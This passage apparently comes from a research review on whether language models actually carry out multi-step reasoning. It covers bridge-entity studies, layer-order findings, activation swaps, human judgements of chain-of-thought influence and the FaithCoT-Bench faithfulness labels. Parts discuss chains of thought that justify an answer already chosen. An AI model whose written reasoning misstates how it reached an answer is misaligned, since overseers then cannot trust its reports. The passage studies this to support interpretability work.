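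The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The swap changed the answer, so that route can't have been decisive here, but a stronger one could have kept the answer at Austin. The two steps would then be a true but incomplete account of what the model did. The example is good evidence that a model can follow a two-step graph, but it covers only one prompt and an older model.

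### Why newer studies disagree about the bridge entity

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found far less evidence of bridge entities. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,302 facts the model had learned about who wrote particular works. When the model was prompted directly for the author, the author's name was among the ten most prominent words in its internal state 78% of the time. When it was prompted instead for where "the person who wrote" the work died, the name was among the top ten at most 0.1% of the time at every layer examined from the 8th to the 26th.

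Much of the difference from the 2024 results may come from the method. The newer study checked which words the internal state most strongly suggested, but Biran and colleagues had pointed out that Patchscopes can recover an entity even when its name isn't among those words. Qwen also answered 27% of the two-step questions correctly, so it must have represented some authors in a form the check couldn't detect, or answered some questions without identifying the author.

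Part of the problem seems to lie in the model. When the researchers replaced the state at the bridge position with the one the model produces when it reads the author's name, accuracy rose from 27% to 39%. The paper concludes that the model had stored these facts as answers to give, which made them hard to use as a starting point for another fact. The researchers also fitted a linear conversion between the two forms on half of the authors, but it did not help with the other half.

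*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that the form of the representation matters. During training, the researchers took a bridge entity's representation from one fact and pasted it into a two-step question that reached the same entity through a different fact. They conclude that models learn to answer new two-step questions as these representations gradually become more alike. A swap meant to test a decomposition could therefore fail even when the model uses the bridge entity, because the replacement came from a context where the model represents entities differently. Pasting in the *same* entity from another context would be a useful control. If that alone changes the answer, a failed swap with a different entity is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the bridge entity.

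Estimates of how often language models use a bridge entity vary with the model, the kind of fact and the method, so there is no single figure. Most of the available percentages measure whether researchers could find the entity inside the model, not whether the answer depended on it.

### When the answer appears before the steps

When questions have more steps, the order in which entities become recoverable across a model's layers matches the order of the steps less well. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps that two small models had answered correctly, along with all their parts. On two-step questions, the bridge entity became recoverable at an earlier layer than the answer, as in the earlier work. On four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer was recoverable from the end of the question at layer 4.2 on average,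 while the *first* bridge entity became recoverable from the words naming the starting point only at layer 5.6.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers retrieve many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later layers select from them. To test whether the early signals matter, they disrupted the internal state at different places and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, the weaker model, disrupting early layers at the end of the question lowered this probability more than disrupting them at the starting point, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, disruption at the end of the question had much less effect.

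An early answer doesn't rule out step-by-step work. The last words of a question often reveal what kind of answer it needs, so a model could form a likely guess in its early layers and confirm it through the steps later. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, although the main result held after Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful cases. The GPT-J results include only 42 four-step questions. Still, a decomposition that lists four facts in order may be a poor description of when, or even whether, the model worked out each one.

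Parallel routes like these make any swap harder to interpret. If a direct association and a chain of facts both support 1999, changing the film might make 1999 less likely without changing the answer. A test that records only the final answer would miss the film's influence. Measuring the change in each answer's probability would reveal it, but a step graph doesn't predict how large that change should be.

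It is also hard to estimate how common direct routes are. In another experiment, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* replaced the starting point of each question with one that had a different bridge entity. The model still gave the original answer 7.9% of the time, which suggests it was ignoring the starting point in those cases. But this test can't detect a route that goes directly from the starting point to the answer, such as the one from Dallas to Austin.

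### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Few users can inspect a model's internal state, so most have to judge its reasoning by reading it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple school mathematics problems. For each test item, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. They counted the removed sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed.

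Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they chose which of four sentences had influenced a later one, and they were shown how the later sentence would begin without the influential one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to 40%. Neither a scientific background nor spending longer on a question made a noticeable difference.

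One example suggests a less dramatic reading of this result. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might reasonably choose the earlier sentence that repeated the problem's figures, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to write what it should find first.

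Removing the repeated figures made no difference, presumably because the model could still read them in the problem. This is another case of parallel routes, so a sentence can contain information the model uses and still fail the test. The sentence about breaking the problem down affected what the model wrote next, but perhaps not how it calculated the answer. The study shows that people are poor at predicting how a text would change without one of its sentences, but they may be better at identifying the facts or calculations behind an answer. People's scores also varied by model, from 21% for Qwen3 to 38% for DeepSeek-R1.

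*FaithCoT-Bench* depends on a similar ability, since two experts labelled chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful by reading them. The chains came from four models and covered logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts looked mainly for reasoning that seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen, and for reasoning whose steps did not really connect to the question or the answer. The most common specific sign was a skipped step.

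The benchmark's published counts show how closely these labels follow correctness:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

This could be because the experts were reacting to bad arguments, or because faithfulness really does drop when models are wrong. The experts' agreement was high, but they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. They could also agree that a chain looks unfaithful without knowing how the model reached its answer.

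A skipped step is especially weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Break's high-level decompositions also skip steps, and that alone doesn't make them unfaithful. A model may perform a comparison without mentioning it, or write out a comparison it never used. Of the 11 automatic methods *FaithCoT-Bench* compared, those in which another language model read the chain generally agreed best with the experts. This agreement doesn't validate the experts' labels, because the experts and the language models both judged the visible text. *FaithCoT-Bench* leaves the comparison of these visible signs with the models' internal processes to future work.

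### What Break and R3 would need

Break already provides programs to test, and some tests don't require intermediate answers. For example, researchers could give a model the question "How many states border Colorado?" and the same question about another state, then copy the internal representation of the bordering states from the second question into the first. If the model follows the program, it should now answer the first question with the second question's answer, so researchers only need the final answers to check the result.

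However, the swap could succeed without any counting afterwards, because the copied internal state may already include the final count. A stronger test would paste the list of bordering states into a question that uses it differently, such as one asking which bordering state is largest. The predicted answer would then be the largest state on the copied list. Finding that answer usually requires the list itself, which Break doesn't include.

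For many of Break's database questions, researchers could get such lists by running the steps as queries, as Wolfson, Deutch and Berant did with most of the decompositions they tried. For questions about text, someone would have to write the intermediate answers, which R3's format includes. In R3's football example, a researcher could replace the 29-yard field goal with a 45-yard one, rerun the program, and predict that the count of field goals over 40 yards will rise from 2 to 3. But R3's annotations aren't public, so MuSiQue and MoNaCo are currently better starting points.

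None of these datasets systematically lists the other valid decompositions of each question, or the swaps that would distinguish them. It would also help to mark questions that a model can answer without the steps, for example because a match report already gives the total number of touchdowns. Annotators could add all of this without knowing anything about a particular model. This would avoid Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to gold labels for faithfulness, because annotators would label only what each program predicts, and the experiment would test which program, if any, the model follows.

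However, researchers can't use annotation to locate the intermediate answers inside a model. They have to search for them again in each new model, and for most commercial models, only the developer has the access to do so.
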